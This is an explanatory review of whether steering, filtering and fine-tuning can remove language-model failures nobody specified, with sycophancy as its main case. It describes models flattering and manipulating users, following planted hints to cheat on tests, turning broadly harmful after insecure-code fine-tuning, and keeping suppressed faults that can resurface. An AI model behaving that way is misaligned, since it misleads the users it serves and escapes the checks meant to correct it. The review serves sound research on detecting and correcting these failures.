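# Whether steering, filtering and fine-tuning can remove failures of language models that nobody specified in advance

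## What does it mean to remove a failure that nobody specified?

A language model is a program that produces text one word or piece of a word at a time. Developers do not write its behaviour line by line. They train it on a very large body of text, train it further towards the conduct they want, and then test it to see how it behaves. They have three main ways to correct behaviour they dislike: altering the model's internal activity while it runs (steering), screening its answers before a user sees them (filtering), and training it again (fine-tuning). Each method requires some description of the fault, even if it is only a set of examples. This is a problem when nobody foresaw the fault or nobody can say exactly what it consists of.

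One well-documented case is an April 2025 update to GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. OpenAI released it over 24 and 25 April, when about 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), OpenAI's post-mortem of 2 May, reports that the new version flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them towards impulsive actions. This behaviour is usually called sycophancy, which means agreeing with or flattering a user at the expense of accuracy or good advice. Simon Willison, a software developer who follows the behaviour of AI systems, told Fortune (2025) that people might now make important life decisions based on advice that was only meant to make them feel good.

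The update had passed its tests. It generally did well on OpenAI's offline evaluations, which are fixed sets of questions on mathematics, coding, chat, personality and general usefulness. In an A/B test, the small number of users who tried the new version seemed to like it. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with direct harm by malicious users. No launch test measured sycophancy, although OpenAI was researching neighbouring problems such as emotional reliance. Some of the expert testers who talk to each candidate model before release reported that its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but their worry was more about tone and style, and nobody flagged sycophancy. OpenAI gave more weight to the good test results than to the testers' vague unease, and released the update.

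By Sunday the mistake was clear. Late that night OpenAI changed the system prompt, the standing instructions that precede every conversation, to reduce the worst of the effect. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day.

### Unforeseen faults and undefined ones

By OpenAI's own account, staff had discussed the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the Model Spec, the public document that sets out how the company's models should behave, explicitly discouraged it. In *Is ChatGPT actually fixed now?*, the former OpenAI safety researcher Steven Adler concluded that the company had not run the right tests. He then asked what tests for sycophancy would have shown.

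What it means to remove sycophancy depends on what counts as sycophancy, and OpenAI's own description changed within three days. OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published on 29 April, described an update that was "overly flattering or agreeable". By 2 May, OpenAI had broadened the description to include encouraging anger, impulsive action and negative emotion. A tester working from the earlier wording would check whether the model praises bad work or agrees with false claims, but might never check whether it encourages a user's fury at a relative. Single answers are also weak evidence, because the same warm sentence can be kind to one user and flattering to another. It may take a few hundred conversations to tell whether the model is too sycophantic overall.

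OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes a fault that did surprise the company. Starting with GPT-5.1, its models began to put goblins, gremlins and other creatures into their metaphors. Use of "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175% after that model's launch, and "gremlin" by 52%. Nobody had a test for this or could reasonably have been expected to write one. A single goblin in an answer was harmless, but once a safety researcher had noticed a few and asked for a check, the habit was easy to measure by counting the words. The counts helped OpenAI trace a cause. Users who had chosen a "Nerdy" personality for ChatGPT received 2.5% of all its responses but 66.7% of its goblins, and a reward that OpenAI had designed to encourage that personality turned out to favour answers with creatures in them.

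An *unspecified failure* is unwanted behaviour for which the developer had no definition, example or test when making the correction. The goblins were unspecified until somebody noticed them, and after that they were easy to specify. A *diffuse behaviour* appears as a pattern across many answers, or in several forms, so no single answer or feature defines it. Sycophancy is diffuse even though it has a name. In October 2026, a year and a half after the rollback, *Egy korszak véget ér*, a Hungarian article from PCWPlus, described OpenAI as increasingly emphasising that ChatGPT should contradict its users when they are wrong. A failure can also be both unspecified and diffuse. If a model nudged its users towards some opinion over many weeks, in a way no tester had thought to look for, the failure would be unspecified today and still hard to define after its discovery.

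### What each method has to be told

Understanding steering requires a rough picture of what happens inside a model. Nearly all current language models are transformers. A transformer turns each piece of text into a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. The numbers it computes at each layer are its activations. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) describes the main channel between layers as a "residual stream". Each word position has its own stream, a list of hundreds of numbers in a small model and tens of thousands in a large one. Every layer reads from the stream, computes something and adds the result back in. The stream at any layer is therefore the sum of the original word's numbers and everything earlier layers have added, and each addition stays unless a later layer cancels it. After the last layer, the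 model converts the stream into probabilities for the next word.

Layers communicate by adding to the stream. In steering, a developer adds to it too, and the later layers process that addition like any other. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) introduced a version that uses two copies of each of many two-option questions, one ending in the answer that shows a behaviour and the other in the answer that shows its opposite. The researchers recorded the activations at the answer letter in both copies and averaged the difference over many pairs to get a steering vector. Adding a multiple of this vector while the model writes pushes the text towards the behaviour, and subtracting it pushes the text the other way. When the researchers asked a Llama 2 model what it thought of eating only dessert at every meal, it called this a great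 idea with the sycophancy vector added, and replied that it could not recommend such a diet with the vector subtracted. The model's weights, the stored numbers that training sets, were the same in both runs.

In steering, the developer describes a fault through a set of contrasting examples, and the steering vector captures only the average difference between the two sides. The model can generate these examples itself. *What Models Express, Suppress, and Resist* (2026), which covers 53 traits, obtains both sides by instructing the model to show a trait and then instructing it not to, but someone must still describe the trait in a sentence or two. *Fine-Grained Activation Steering* (2026) calls the dependence on contrasting pairs an inherent limitation of existing steering methods. *AutoLexSteer* (2026) points out that the two sides often also differ in length, syntax or framing, so the vector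 may pick up differences the developer never meant to describe.

An output filter leaves the model unchanged. A separate program reads each finished answer and lets it through, flags it, blocks it or rewrites it. The program may be a small classifier that scores every answer. The developer chooses the score at which to block, and a stricter setting stops more bad answers but also more good ones. The program may instead be a second language model that applies a written policy. That policy, or the labelled answers used to train the classifier, provides the description of the fault. For goblins, the policy could be a word list, though even that requires judgement. When OpenAI searched the training data of a later model, GPT-5.5, for creature words, the investigators added raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons to the list and found that most mentions of frogs were legitimate. Flattery can't be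 reduced to such a list, so a person labelling answers has to decide whether each one, on its own, flatters, which is hard when the behaviour is diffuse.

Fine-tuning changes the weights. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) divides current practice into three parts. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate good answers written by people or other models. In preference fine-tuning, raters compare answers. Developers typically train a second model to predict which answers the raters would choose, then train the language model to score well on those predictions. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards replaces the rater with a checking procedure, which suits mathematics and code, where an answer is right or wrong. In each case the model imitates answers or tries them out, and the developer's description of the fault consists of the example answers,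 the comparisons or the checker.

Preference training can train against a failure that nobody has defined, as long as raters reliably prefer answers without it. Lambert writes that the technique emerged primarily for "hard-to-specify problems". A person who could never define a good letter of condolence can still say which of two is better, and raters can likewise prefer the less sycophantic answer without defining sycophancy. But if raters enjoy flattery, training will reward it. The April update illustrates this problem. One of its changes was an additional reward based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down that users give to answers, and users sometimes favour the more agreeable answer. OpenAI believes that the update's changes together weakened the primary reward signal, which had been holding sycophancy in check.

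### Removing a behaviour and suppressing it

When a correction seems to work and the bad answers stop, it may have removed the behaviour, so that the model no longer contains what produced it. Or it may have only suppressed the behaviour, so that the mechanism is still there but doesn't show under the conditions tested. A filter can only suppress a behaviour because it doesn't change the model, and steering lasts only as long as the developer keeps adding the vector. Instructions also work only while they are present. For example, OpenAI dealt with mentions of goblins in Codex, its coding tool, partly by adding a line to the tool's instructions, and it published a command that starts Codex without that line for users who want the goblins back.

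A fine-tuned model's answers alone don't show whether a failure has been removed or only suppressed. In *Two Timescales of Forgetting in Fine-tuning of Language Models*, Luo, Lee and colleagues (2026) trained small transformers on sequences from an artificial grammar, deleted half of the grammar's rules, and continued training on sequences that used only the other half. The share of output that followed the deleted rules soon fell from about one half to near zero. But when a deleted rule appeared in the input, the models still interpreted it correctly and predicted what came next, and their activations for deleted and kept variants of the same symbol stayed almost identical. That ability decayed only after orders of magnitude more training. Suppression time grew with the inverse of the learning rate (the size of each training step) and forgetting time with the inverse of its square, so halving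 the rate doubled the first and quadrupled the second. The researchers also found a similar gap between suppression and forgetting in a model trained on two languages and then fine-tuned on one. These were small models and simple tasks, so the ratios may not carry over to a commercial system. The main worry is that the outputs changed long before the ability behind them did.

One way to tell removal from suppression is therefore to check, as Luo and colleagues did, whether the model still internally represents what it has stopped saying. Another is to train the model further and see whether the failure returns. In *Suppressing Misaligned Behaviors in Language Models, Durably*, He, Jiang and colleagues (2026) taught the open-weight model GPT-OSS-20B to cheat on multiple-choice questions by following a planted hint towards a wrong option. It then switched to the hinted answer on 70.3% of the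 questions it could answer correctly without the hint. Supervised fine-tuning on honest answers cut this to 5.9%. When they trained the corrected model on 6,000 reasoning examples unrelated to cheating, the rate rose to 11.1%, so some of the tendency had presumably survived the fine-tuning. It is less clear that what survived was the habit they had taught, because the original model already followed such hints 26.1% of the time.

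Retraining on the data that caused the fault is a harsher test, but its results are harder to interpret. He et al. made a second misbehaving model by fine-tuning on insecure computer code, which leads models to give harmful answers to unrelated questions. Supervised fine-tuning on general safety data reduced the share of harmful answers from 29.5% to 3.83%, and training on another 18,000 examples of insecure code raised it to 14.82%. That rise may not mean the fault had survived, since a model wholly free of it might also acquire it from 18,000 such examples, as the original model did from the same dataset. A comparison with a model that never misbehaved would be more informative. If the fault returns faster in the repaired model than it first appears in the other, some of it was still there. He et al.'s own method, which trains a model to recover from the middle of a bad answer, kept the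 rate under 2% throughout the same retraining. This suggests the repair is durable, but the method must have done more than remove the fault, because the original model began without the fault and still acquired it.

Unusual inputs also test whether a failure has been removed. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, note that dormant capabilities can resurface through jailbreaks (prompts that get around safety training), a little fine-tuning, or the deletion of parts of the network. They argue that this happens because fine-tuning directly supervises only what a model does and leaves its inner knowledge largely unchanged. They cite earlier work that likened fine-tuning to changing a "wrapper" around a stable set of capabilities. *TuCo* (2025) reports a similar finding from synthetic tasks, where the wrappers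 usually occupied a small part of the network and more fine-tuning easily removed them.

All of these tests work only if the tester knows what to look for. A tester can probe for a deleted grammar rule, or watch for cheating to return, because somebody has already named the problem. If a correction happens to suppress a fault that nobody has named, nobody can check whether it is gone.

### Why no correction aims at an unspecified failure

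The difficulty can be set out as an argument.

1. A correction needs a signal that separates bad behaviour from good.
2. The signal covers only the cases that somebody sampled and labelled, or described in words.
3. An unspecified failure is not among those cases.
4. So no correction aims at an unspecified failure. Luck aside, the failure will go away only if the correction generalises from related cases, or if training towards good behaviour in general happens to cover it, or if somebody finds it first and so specifies it.

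Step 3 is true by definition. Step 1 is close to being true by definition, although the ChatGPT rollback shows that very little signal may be enough. OpenAI did not have to define sycophancy to restore the earlier version of GPT-4o; it only had to judge that the earlier version was better. A rollback requires an earlier version without the fault, and it discards whatever else the update improved. It also leaves in place any faults the two versions share, which is one reason to take seriously Adler's question of whether ChatGPT was actually fixed.

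The empirical disagreement is about step 2. Labels are always finite, but their effects may extend beyond the labelled cases, and how far they extend has to be measured. Bad behaviour can spread widely. Models fine-tuned on insecure code gave harmful advice to people who had said they were bored, and the goblins spread from the Nerdy personality into unrelated conversations. Good behaviour may spread in the same way, and the result from He and colleagues gives this idea some support. They could not build examples aimed at the fault that insecure code had caused, since no particular cue sets it off, but general safety data still removed most of the visible misbehaviour. This evidence is limited because they knew about the fault beforehand, compared three sources of safety data and kept the one that performed best. A developer cannot choose data that way for a fault nobody has noticed.

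There is also evidence that some corrections barely generalise. When Panickssery and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 2 on multiple-choice questions about sycophancy, the effect did not carry over to open-ended ones. Those two tasks are much more alike than writing computer code and responding to bored users, and sycophancy was a behaviour with a name and a dataset. So human judgements of similarity are a poor guide to where a correction will generalise.

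Training a model towards good behaviour in general requires a description of good answers instead of a list of failures. In latent adversarial training, a method from Casper and colleagues, the model learns to give correct or harmless answers while an algorithm disturbs its activations to make this as hard as possible. The disturbance is meant to trigger faults that no known prompt would. Casper and colleagues found that the method usually improved resistance to attacks that were not used in training, but in some configurations it made a language model more susceptible to a hidden fault they had planted in it.

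Once somebody finds a failure, removing it becomes an ordinary problem, provided they find it in time. Whether a failure is specified in advance therefore depends on people and schedules as much as on models. OpenAI traced its models' goblin mentions to a reward, withdrew that reward and filtered creature words out of its training data. But GPT-5.5 was already in training by then, and employees saw the goblin mentions again when they tried it in Codex.

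## Are flattery and manipulation single behaviours that can be targeted?

Having a name for sycophancy helps a developer correct it only if the name refers to a single behaviour. If two people apply the name to different answers, they will label training data inconsistently. If a model can stop agreeing with false claims and still flatter its users, a test for agreement won't detect the flattery. And if separate mechanisms in the model produce the two behaviours, changing one mechanism may not affect the other.

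### Competing definitions of sycophancy

Dictionaries define sycophancy as insincere praise of powerful people for personal gain. AI researchers have mostly dropped the motive, which they cannot observe in a model, but they disagree about which behaviours count. *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (2026) notes that studies have variously measured whether models agree with false claims, endorse a user's conduct in a personal conflict, support a user's politics or fail to question how a user frames a problem. In its own experiments, sycophancy means actively affirming the user's views, whether or not they are right. *Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) argues that most existing definitions are too narrow and leave out alignment with the user's emotions.

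Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, reviewed 70 papers and sorted them by whether the model defers to the user's position or to the user as a person, and whether it does so openly or through tone, framing and omission. Open agreement with a checkable error appeared in 44 of the papers. Only one covered indirect deference to a user's abilities, such as quietly lowering the standard for someone's work. The choice of behaviour changes the results. SycEval, a benchmark that tests whether a model gives way to factual rebuttals, ranks Gemini as the most sycophantic model it tested, while ELEPHANT, which looks at validation and framing in personal advice, ranks it as the least. Both rankings could be correct, since they measure different behaviours.

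Ye and colleagues also asked 106 experts to rate 24 descriptions of model behaviour from highly non-sycophantic (−3) to highly sycophantic (+3). While 94.3% of the experts agreed that sycophancy is a significant problem in current systems, they agreed much less about what it is. The reliability of a single expert's ratings was 0.184, meaning that differences between the behaviours accounted for only about 18% of the variation in individual scores. The reliability of the average over all 106 experts was 0.960. By the standard formula linking these two figures, a developer would need about 18 such experts per item to reach a reliability of 0.8. The experts rated short descriptions, and real conversations might be easier or harder to judge, but one or two labellers per answer seem a weak basis for a training set.

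The disagreement depended on what the model deferred to and how openly it did so. Experts counted deference to a user's position as sycophantic whether the model expressed it openly (an average rating of 1.13) or indirectly (1.20). They also counted open deference to the user as a person, such as unwarranted praise (1.15), but rated indirect forms, such as softened feedback, close to neutral (0.14).

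Li, Barry and colleagues (2026), in *When Helpfulness Becomes Sycophancy*, propose a rule for drawing the line. They describe sycophancy as a boundary failure between social alignment (being polite, empathic and supportive) and epistemic integrity (staying grounded in evidence and correcting people when necessary). An answer is sycophantic only if it meets three conditions:

1. The user expresses or implies a belief, preference or self-image.
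2. The answer moves towards it.
3. That movement makes the answer worse as a piece of reasoning, for example by accepting a doubtful premise, overstating certainty or leaving out a correction.

The third condition doesn't require a false statement, so the rule can cover matters of opinion, but someone has to judge what a sound answer would have contained. In a pilot, three annotators applied the rule to 48 exchanges and reached a Krippendorff's alpha of 0.67 on the final label, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance. That is encouraging for such a contested word, but two of the three annotators co-wrote the paper, and the exchanges were short and synthetic.

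*The Social Sycophancy Scale* (Rehani, Oldemburgo de Mello and colleagues, 2026) instead bases its measure on what readers perceive. Across three studies, 877 people each read a conversation with a chatbot and rated it on a list of statements. The final scale has eight statements in three groups: uncritical agreement, obsequiousness (excessive flattery and eagerness to please) and excitement. Three factors fitted the ratings better than one, although the analysis also found a general factor behind all three. That general factor may come partly from the study design. In the two studies that established the scale, the researchers told one chatbot to agree and flatter and another to challenge the user, so ratings of agreement and flattery would rise together even if a model could show either alone.

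People also responded differently to each group. They trusted obsequious chatbots less and excited ones more, while uncritical agreement had almost no relation to trust. A correction that lowered the total score could therefore remove enthusiasm that people liked and leave much of the agreement in place.

### Three hard cases

Suppose a user correctly complains that a landlord has unlawfully kept a deposit. A model that agrees has moved towards the user's view without reasoning any worse, so it is not sycophantic under Li and colleagues' rule. The same answer would score high for uncritical agreement on the Social Sycophancy Scale, because the statements in that group cover whether the chatbot supported the user's viewpoint, disagreed or questioned assumptions, but not whether it had reason to disagree. Training a model to score low could therefore lead it to invent objections.

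Whether praise counts as flattery depends even more on context. Li and colleagues imagine a user who says that their advisor is overreacting and that their paper's introduction is clear enough for a top conference. One answer mentions the introduction's strengths and suggests checking whether it anticipates reviewers' concerns. Another says that the advisor is too cautious and that more revision would waste time. Both are friendly, but the second leaves out a caveat that the user needs. *Sycophantic Praise* (2026) accounts for context by judging praise against the quality of the contribution and the user's expected ability. By this measure, GPT-5.4 praised excessively 53.9% of the time on moral reasoning tasks, and DeepSeek V4 Flash 67.7%.

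The definitions conflict most over how to comfort a grieving person. A widow might say that the hospital killed her husband. Under the three-condition rule, a model shows ordinary empathy if it tells her that her anger makes sense without agreeing about the hospital. If it endorses the accusation with no evidence, its reply no longer counts as ordinary empathy. Ye and colleagues report that OpenAI's Model Spec has drawn a similar distinction since October 2025, under which the model should affirm a user's emotional experience but not any "ungrounded belief". People may not separate empathy from sycophancy so neatly. In Rehani and colleagues' data, chatbots that people rated as more sycophantic also seemed more empathetic to them, with correlations of 0.32 and 0.24 in the two main studies. If a model is trained on raters' impressions, learning to flatter less may also make it colder.

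### Agreement and praise inside the model

Several behaviours that share a name can come from a single mechanism, so disagreement about the definition doesn't settle whether one correction would be enough. Vennemeyer, Duong and colleagues (2025) looked for the mechanism in *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing*. They first sorted the model's answers by whether they agreed with the user and whether they were correct.

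| | Answer is correct | Answer is incorrect |
|---|---|---|
| Model agrees with the user | Genuine agreement | Sycophantic agreement |
| Model disagrees with the user | Correct disagreement | Incorrect disagreement |

The researchers labelled agreement as sycophantic when the model repeated a user's wrong answer, such as 18 − 12 = 5, and as genuine when it repeated the correct one. They used a separate label, praise, for exaggerated compliments to the user, whether or not the answer was correct. To make sure the compliments were excessive, they introduced the user as a mathematics professor at the California Institute of Technology, for whom simple sums would not be a sign of brilliance.

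They built nine datasets from arithmetic and simple facts, such as which country a city is in or what a Spanish word means. They kept only questions that the model answered correctly and consistently when no user had offered an opinion, to avoid mistaking ignorance for deference. They then computed a direction in the residual stream for each behaviour at each layer, using the same method as for a steering vector.

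The cosine similarity between two such directions is 1 if they point the same way and 0 if they are at right angles. In the open-weight model Qwen3-30B, the directions for sycophantic and genuine agreement had a cosine similarity of about 0.99 in layers 2 to 10. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, and the two directions partly realigned from layer 30 onwards. The praise direction's similarity to each of them stayed below 0.2 throughout. Four other models, with 4 billion to 70 billion weights, showed the same general pattern.

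Early layers thus seem to represent only that the model is agreeing, while later ones distinguish agreeing with a truth from agreeing with an error. The later distinction may partly reflect how the model represents truth in general, because on questions the model can answer, sycophantic agreement always produces a false statement and genuine agreement a true one. Vennemeyer and colleagues leave the relation to honesty and deception open.

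Different directions can have the same effect, so the researchers also steered three of the models with these directions, one layer at a time. In Qwen3-30B, steering with the direction for sycophantic agreement changed the rate of that behaviour by 16.6 percentage points on average across layers, while the larger of the changes in the other two behaviours averaged 1.0 point. Steering was least selective for praise in Llama 3.1 8B, where the rate of praise changed by 38.8 points and that of another behaviour by 7.9. Steering remained selective when the researchers first removed the directions of the other two behaviours from the activations.

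Most of this shows that a developer can add one form of sycophancy without adding another, but it is weaker evidence about removal. Once the questions were filtered for known answers, the models almost never agreed sycophantically, so steering could only raise that rate. A harder test used questions that people often get wrong and attached a mistaken guess from the user, such as a secret military base under Denver airport. Before steering, Qwen3-30B agreed with the misinformation 49.8% of the time. Subtracting the vector had a weak but selective effect, lowering this rate to 45.3% and genuine agreement only from 6.2% to 6.0%.

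In longer conversations, where a user keeps pressing a false belief, the separation was also less clear. Adding the sycophantic-agreement vector made the model give in 0.26 turns earlier, compared with 0.02 turns for the genuine-agreement vector. But the two vectors increased the number of times the model changed its stance by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10 respectively. The study had no naturalistic benchmark for praise, so the evidence that praise is independent comes mainly from constructed examples.

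A developer who builds a vector from examples of false agreement probably won't reduce flattery with it. Panickssery and colleagues did steer "sycophancy" as a whole, and Vennemeyer and colleagues explain that this can work because a difference of averages taken over mixed examples overlaps with the direction of every behaviour in the mixture. Such a vector may shift several forms of sycophancy at once, but by amounts nobody chose, and it may also suppress agreement with users who are right.

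### Modes that share their machinery

In *Gotta Catch them all* (July 2026), Jain, Yost and Abdullah also argue that sycophancy is several behaviours, but many of their results point to common parts. They used system prompts to give the open-weight model Gemma-2-9B one of three personas, which accommodated people out of warmth, flattered them to win approval, or gave way to avoid conflict. For each of 948 situations involving social pressure, they subtracted the model's activations under a neutral prompt from its activations under each persona. From layer 14 onwards, a simple classifier could use these differences to tell the three personas apart perfectly. A judge model that read only the answers identified the right condition 57.8% of the time.

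Perfect separation is weaker evidence than it sounds, because three different system prompts will produce different activations in a model even if they set off the same mechanism. Jain and colleagues therefore also tried situations with no persona, and a classifier still separated the modes with 96.7% accuracy at layer 18. But those situations also differ in wording, and the researchers acknowledge that regularities in the text may explain the result.

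The three modes also had much in common. Their strongest directions were nearly parallel, and they differed mainly in weaker ones. They relied mostly on the same attention heads, the components that move information between word positions. Of 96 heads examined, 26 mattered more for the warm mode than for the others, and none was specific to either of the other two. The paper's abstract describes the attention circuitry as distinct, but these results show that it was largely shared, with the warm mode as a partial exception.

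A shared direction may not offer a single correction, because a vector that is very good at producing sycophancy can still be a poor tool for removing it. When the researchers added each mode's eight main directions to a neutral run, they reproduced 98% of the behavioural shift for approval-seeking, 86% for warmth and 40% for conflict avoidance. When they removed the same directions from a run with the persona in place, the effect on the model's next-word predictions was less than 7% of the effect of erasing the whole layer. The model evidently had other ways of producing the same behaviour. This evidence comes from one model, and the researchers did not test whether steering could turn one mode into another.

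The two studies conflict less than their headlines suggest. Vennemeyer and colleagues compared agreement with praise, while Jain and colleagues compared three styles of deference. The direction common to all three may simply represent deference. If so, one correction might work on several styles of deference and still miss compliments to a user whom the model has just contradicted.

### When the same mechanism does useful work

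Correcting sycophancy can also remove useful behaviour. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, argue that factual sycophancy is an excess of the useful tendency to revise an answer in light of information in the conversation. They gave four frontier models multiple-choice questions together with a claim that backed a wrong option, and varied who made the claim. The models followed experts, reference works and lookup tools more often than they followed the user. They also followed the user about as often when told that only an independent grader would see the answer, which is hard to reconcile with the idea that they agree in order to please.

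Models that were less likely to adopt a user's suggestion were also less likely to adopt one from a credible source. Claude Opus 5 adopted 21% of suggestions from users and 27% from credible sources, while Claude Sonnet 5 adopted 78% and 98%. Half of these suggestions were correct and would have improved the answer. Opus 5 would score far better on a test of sycophancy alone, but partly because it tends to reject suggestions whatever their source.

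To look for a common mechanism, the researchers set 1,000 weights to zero in each of two open-weight models with billions of weights, selecting them using only examples of sycophancy. Sycophancy fell, even on new questions and wordings, and general ability barely changed. But the models also became less willing to accept valid corrections from reliable sources. When the researchers repeated the selection using only examples of deference to reliable sources, about a third of the 1,000 weights were the same. By comparison, two selections from different samples of sycophancy examples shared 70–85%, so the overlap is substantial but far from complete. The researchers found no consistent evidence that the mechanism extends to inflated feedback on a user's work or to social validation, which supports the view that these are separate targets.

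This need not contradict Vennemeyer and colleagues, whose steering left genuine agreement nearly untouched, because their main experiments used questions that the model could already answer. Genuine agreement therefore never required it to change its answer. Shapira and colleagues included cases where the model started out wrong and someone corrected it. A fix could pass the first test and fail the second, so a developer who wants specificity needs to run both.

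### Manipulation and persuasion

Manipulation is harder to identify, because most definitions depend on how an influence works or what the influencer intends, and the text of an answer may show neither. Philosophers mainly explain it as influence that bypasses a person's reasoning, as trickery that induces a faulty belief or emotion, or as pressure that stops short of coercion. Many accounts add that the influence is hidden. Persuasion, in contrast, offers reasons that the other person can examine and reject.

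The contrast is clear in principle but hard to apply. A model that tells a hesitant buyer "most people regret waiting" may be passing on relevant evidence or applying pressure, depending on whether the claim is true and what the model has left out. Ye and colleagues describe an experiment that separated a chatbot's validating language from its one-sided presentation of facts. Validation mainly made the chatbot more enjoyable, whereas the one-sided facts mainly made people's attitudes more extreme. A correction aimed at flattery would have left in place the one-sided facts, which had more effect on people's attitudes.

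Some lawmakers have begun to merge flattery and manipulation. A California bill on companion chatbots defines "excessively sycophantic" behaviour as likely to "subvert or impair the user's autonomy, decision making, or choice", which is close to a definition of manipulation. As Ye and colleagues point out, the bill does not specify which behaviours have that effect, so a developer could not use the definition to label a single answer.

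There is much less evidence on whether manipulation is one target or several than there is for sycophancy. The expert survey, the rating scale and the experiments on activations all concern sycophancy, and none measured how often two people agree that an answer is manipulative. Li and colleagues' alpha of 0.67 can't be used as an estimate of that agreement, because their annotators did not have to judge hidden intent or effects on the user that build up over weeks. Agreement on manipulation might well be lower, but that is a guess.

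Another reason not to expect a correction for sycophancy to cover manipulation is that the three-condition rule, like most sycophancy tests, starts from a belief or wish that the user has expressed or implied. Such tests would miss a model that nudged people towards an opinion they had never held.

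## What does a steering vector miss when the behaviour is ambiguous?

A steering vector built from mixed examples of sycophancy will be a mixture of several behaviours. Steering is simple arithmetic, so we can work out what such a mixture removes and what it leaves.

### How steering works

The usual method, difference of means, has four steps.

1. The developer collects examples that show the behaviour and examples that show its opposite, ideally in pairs that match in every other respect.
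2. The model processes each example, and the developer records the activation h at one layer and one word position.
3. The developer averages h over each group and subtracts the second average from the first. The result is the steering vector v.
4. While the model answers users, the developer replaces h at that layer with h′ = h + αv. A positive α strengthens the behaviour and a negative α weakens it.

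The developer still has to choose the layer and the strength α, mostly by trial. The layer matters a great deal. Jain and colleagues could distinguish their three styles of deference most clearly at layer 18 of Gemma-2-9B, but deleting the relevant directions there hardly affected the model's predictions. The same deletion a few layers later disrupted the predictions about 80 times as much, though the effect was still small.

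The steering strength α must be high enough to change the output but low enough to keep the text coherent. In *Playing Devil's Advocate*, Kelkar, Kakaria and colleagues (2026) steered Qwen3-32B so strongly towards a "pacifist" persona that it repeated "the truth that is the truth" in a loop. A suitable α also differs between models. The researchers settled on 2,000 for Gemma 2 27B and 200 for Qwen3-32B, whose activations are smaller.

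A developer can also project the direction out of the activations. If u is v rescaled to length 1, the formula is h′ = h − (h·u)u. The product h·u measures how far h extends along u, so h′ has no component in that direction. Adding a vector shifts every activation equally, whether or not the behaviour is present, whereas projection removes more from activations that extend further along u. The developer doesn't have to choose a strength, but projection also deletes anything else the model represents along u.

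### A worked example

Suppose a model represents agreement and praise on two perpendicular axes, so we can write an activation as (agreement, praise). A developer collects ten pairs of answers, with one answer in each pair labelled "sycophantic" and the other "not sycophantic". In eight pairs the sycophantic answer agrees with a mistake, and in the other two it praises the user extravagantly. If the difference between the activations in each pair has length 1, the average difference is v = (0.8, 0.2).

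The table shows what happens to three kinds of answer when the developer projects v out or instead subtracts 1.25v, just enough to cancel one unit of agreement.

| The answer contains | Before | v projected out | 1.25v subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agreement only | (1, 0) | (0.06, −0.24) | (0, −0.25) |
| Praise only | (0, 1) | (−0.24, 0.94) | (−1, 0.75) |
| Both | (1, 1) | (−0.18, 0.71) | (0, 0.75) |

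Projection leaves about 6% of the agreement in the first answer and 94% of the praise in the second. A test for agreement would make the correction look almost perfect, even though nearly all the praise remains. Both projection and subtraction also have side effects. For example, subtraction pushes the second answer a full unit towards disagreement, although that answer contained no agreement to remove.

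A stronger push does not solve the problem, because removing one unit of praise would take 5v, or (4, 1), which would also move agreement from 1 to −3. The model would probably start contradicting users who are right long before it stopped flattering them. A behaviour that appears in none of the ten pairs would have its own axis, on which v is zero, so neither method would affect it at any strength. The same is true of an unspecified failure unless its direction happens to overlap with v.

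Real activations have thousands of dimensions, and the directions for different behaviours are rarely exactly perpendicular, so the percentages are only illustrative. But researchers can measure how closely the directions from a set of examples align. In the worked example, the agreement pairs have a cosine similarity of 0.97 with v and the praise pairs only 0.24. *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* (2025) reports that steering works best when the differences within individual pairs point the same way. For the behaviours that were hardest to steer, the differences were scattered or even at right angles to the vector. A significant fraction of test cases moved in the opposite direction to the one intended.

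In *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, a master's thesis on Llama 2 7B, Braun (2026) concludes that steering becomes unreliable when no single direction approximates the behaviour well. Braun also compared seven ways of wording the training prompts. The resulting vectors pointed in different directions but worked about equally well, and behaviours that were hard to steer with one wording tended to be hard with the others. Rewording the examples is therefore unlikely to fix a badly defined target. Checking the cosines takes little compute and would catch a mixture like the one above, but it only compares the examples with one another. Ten pairs that all showed false agreement would pass the check, and the vector would miss praise altogether.

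Whether a vector built from one form of sycophancy works on another also depends on the model. *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs* (2026) compares sycophancy about facts with sycophancy about opinions. In Gemma 3 12B, vectors transferred almost completely between the two. In Llama 3.1 8B, transfer reduced the largest change in the sycophancy rate from 59 percentage points to 19 in the opinion condition, and from 22 to 11 in the factual condition. A classifier could tell the two forms apart almost perfectly in both models, so how well they could be told apart did not predict whether one vector would work for both.

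### Testing both sides of a question

A vector that reduces agreement may also reduce agreement with people who are right. Buchan (2026), in *Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy*, tested for this by presenting Llama-3-8B with both sides of 25 topics. For example, the user thought the Earth was flat in some conversations and round in others, and preferred cats in some and dogs in others. Buchan prompted the model to act as a friend in a casual conversation and to say yes or no before explaining its view.

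Without steering, the model usually agreed with both sides of seven topics, including cats versus dogs and tea versus coffee. Buchan classed these as sycophantic, since nobody can sincerely hold both opinions. Average agreement on them was 93.2%, compared with 95.7% for the correct side of well-established facts.

Buchan then averaged the activations that preceded disagreement, subtracted the average of those that preceded agreement, doubled the result and added it at layer 8 of the model's 32. Sycophantic agreement fell by 89% of its starting level and correct agreement by 14%. Both started from similar levels, so their starting points can't explain the gap. A random vector, tried on some of the items, produced a gap of 7 points, compared with 75 for the real one.

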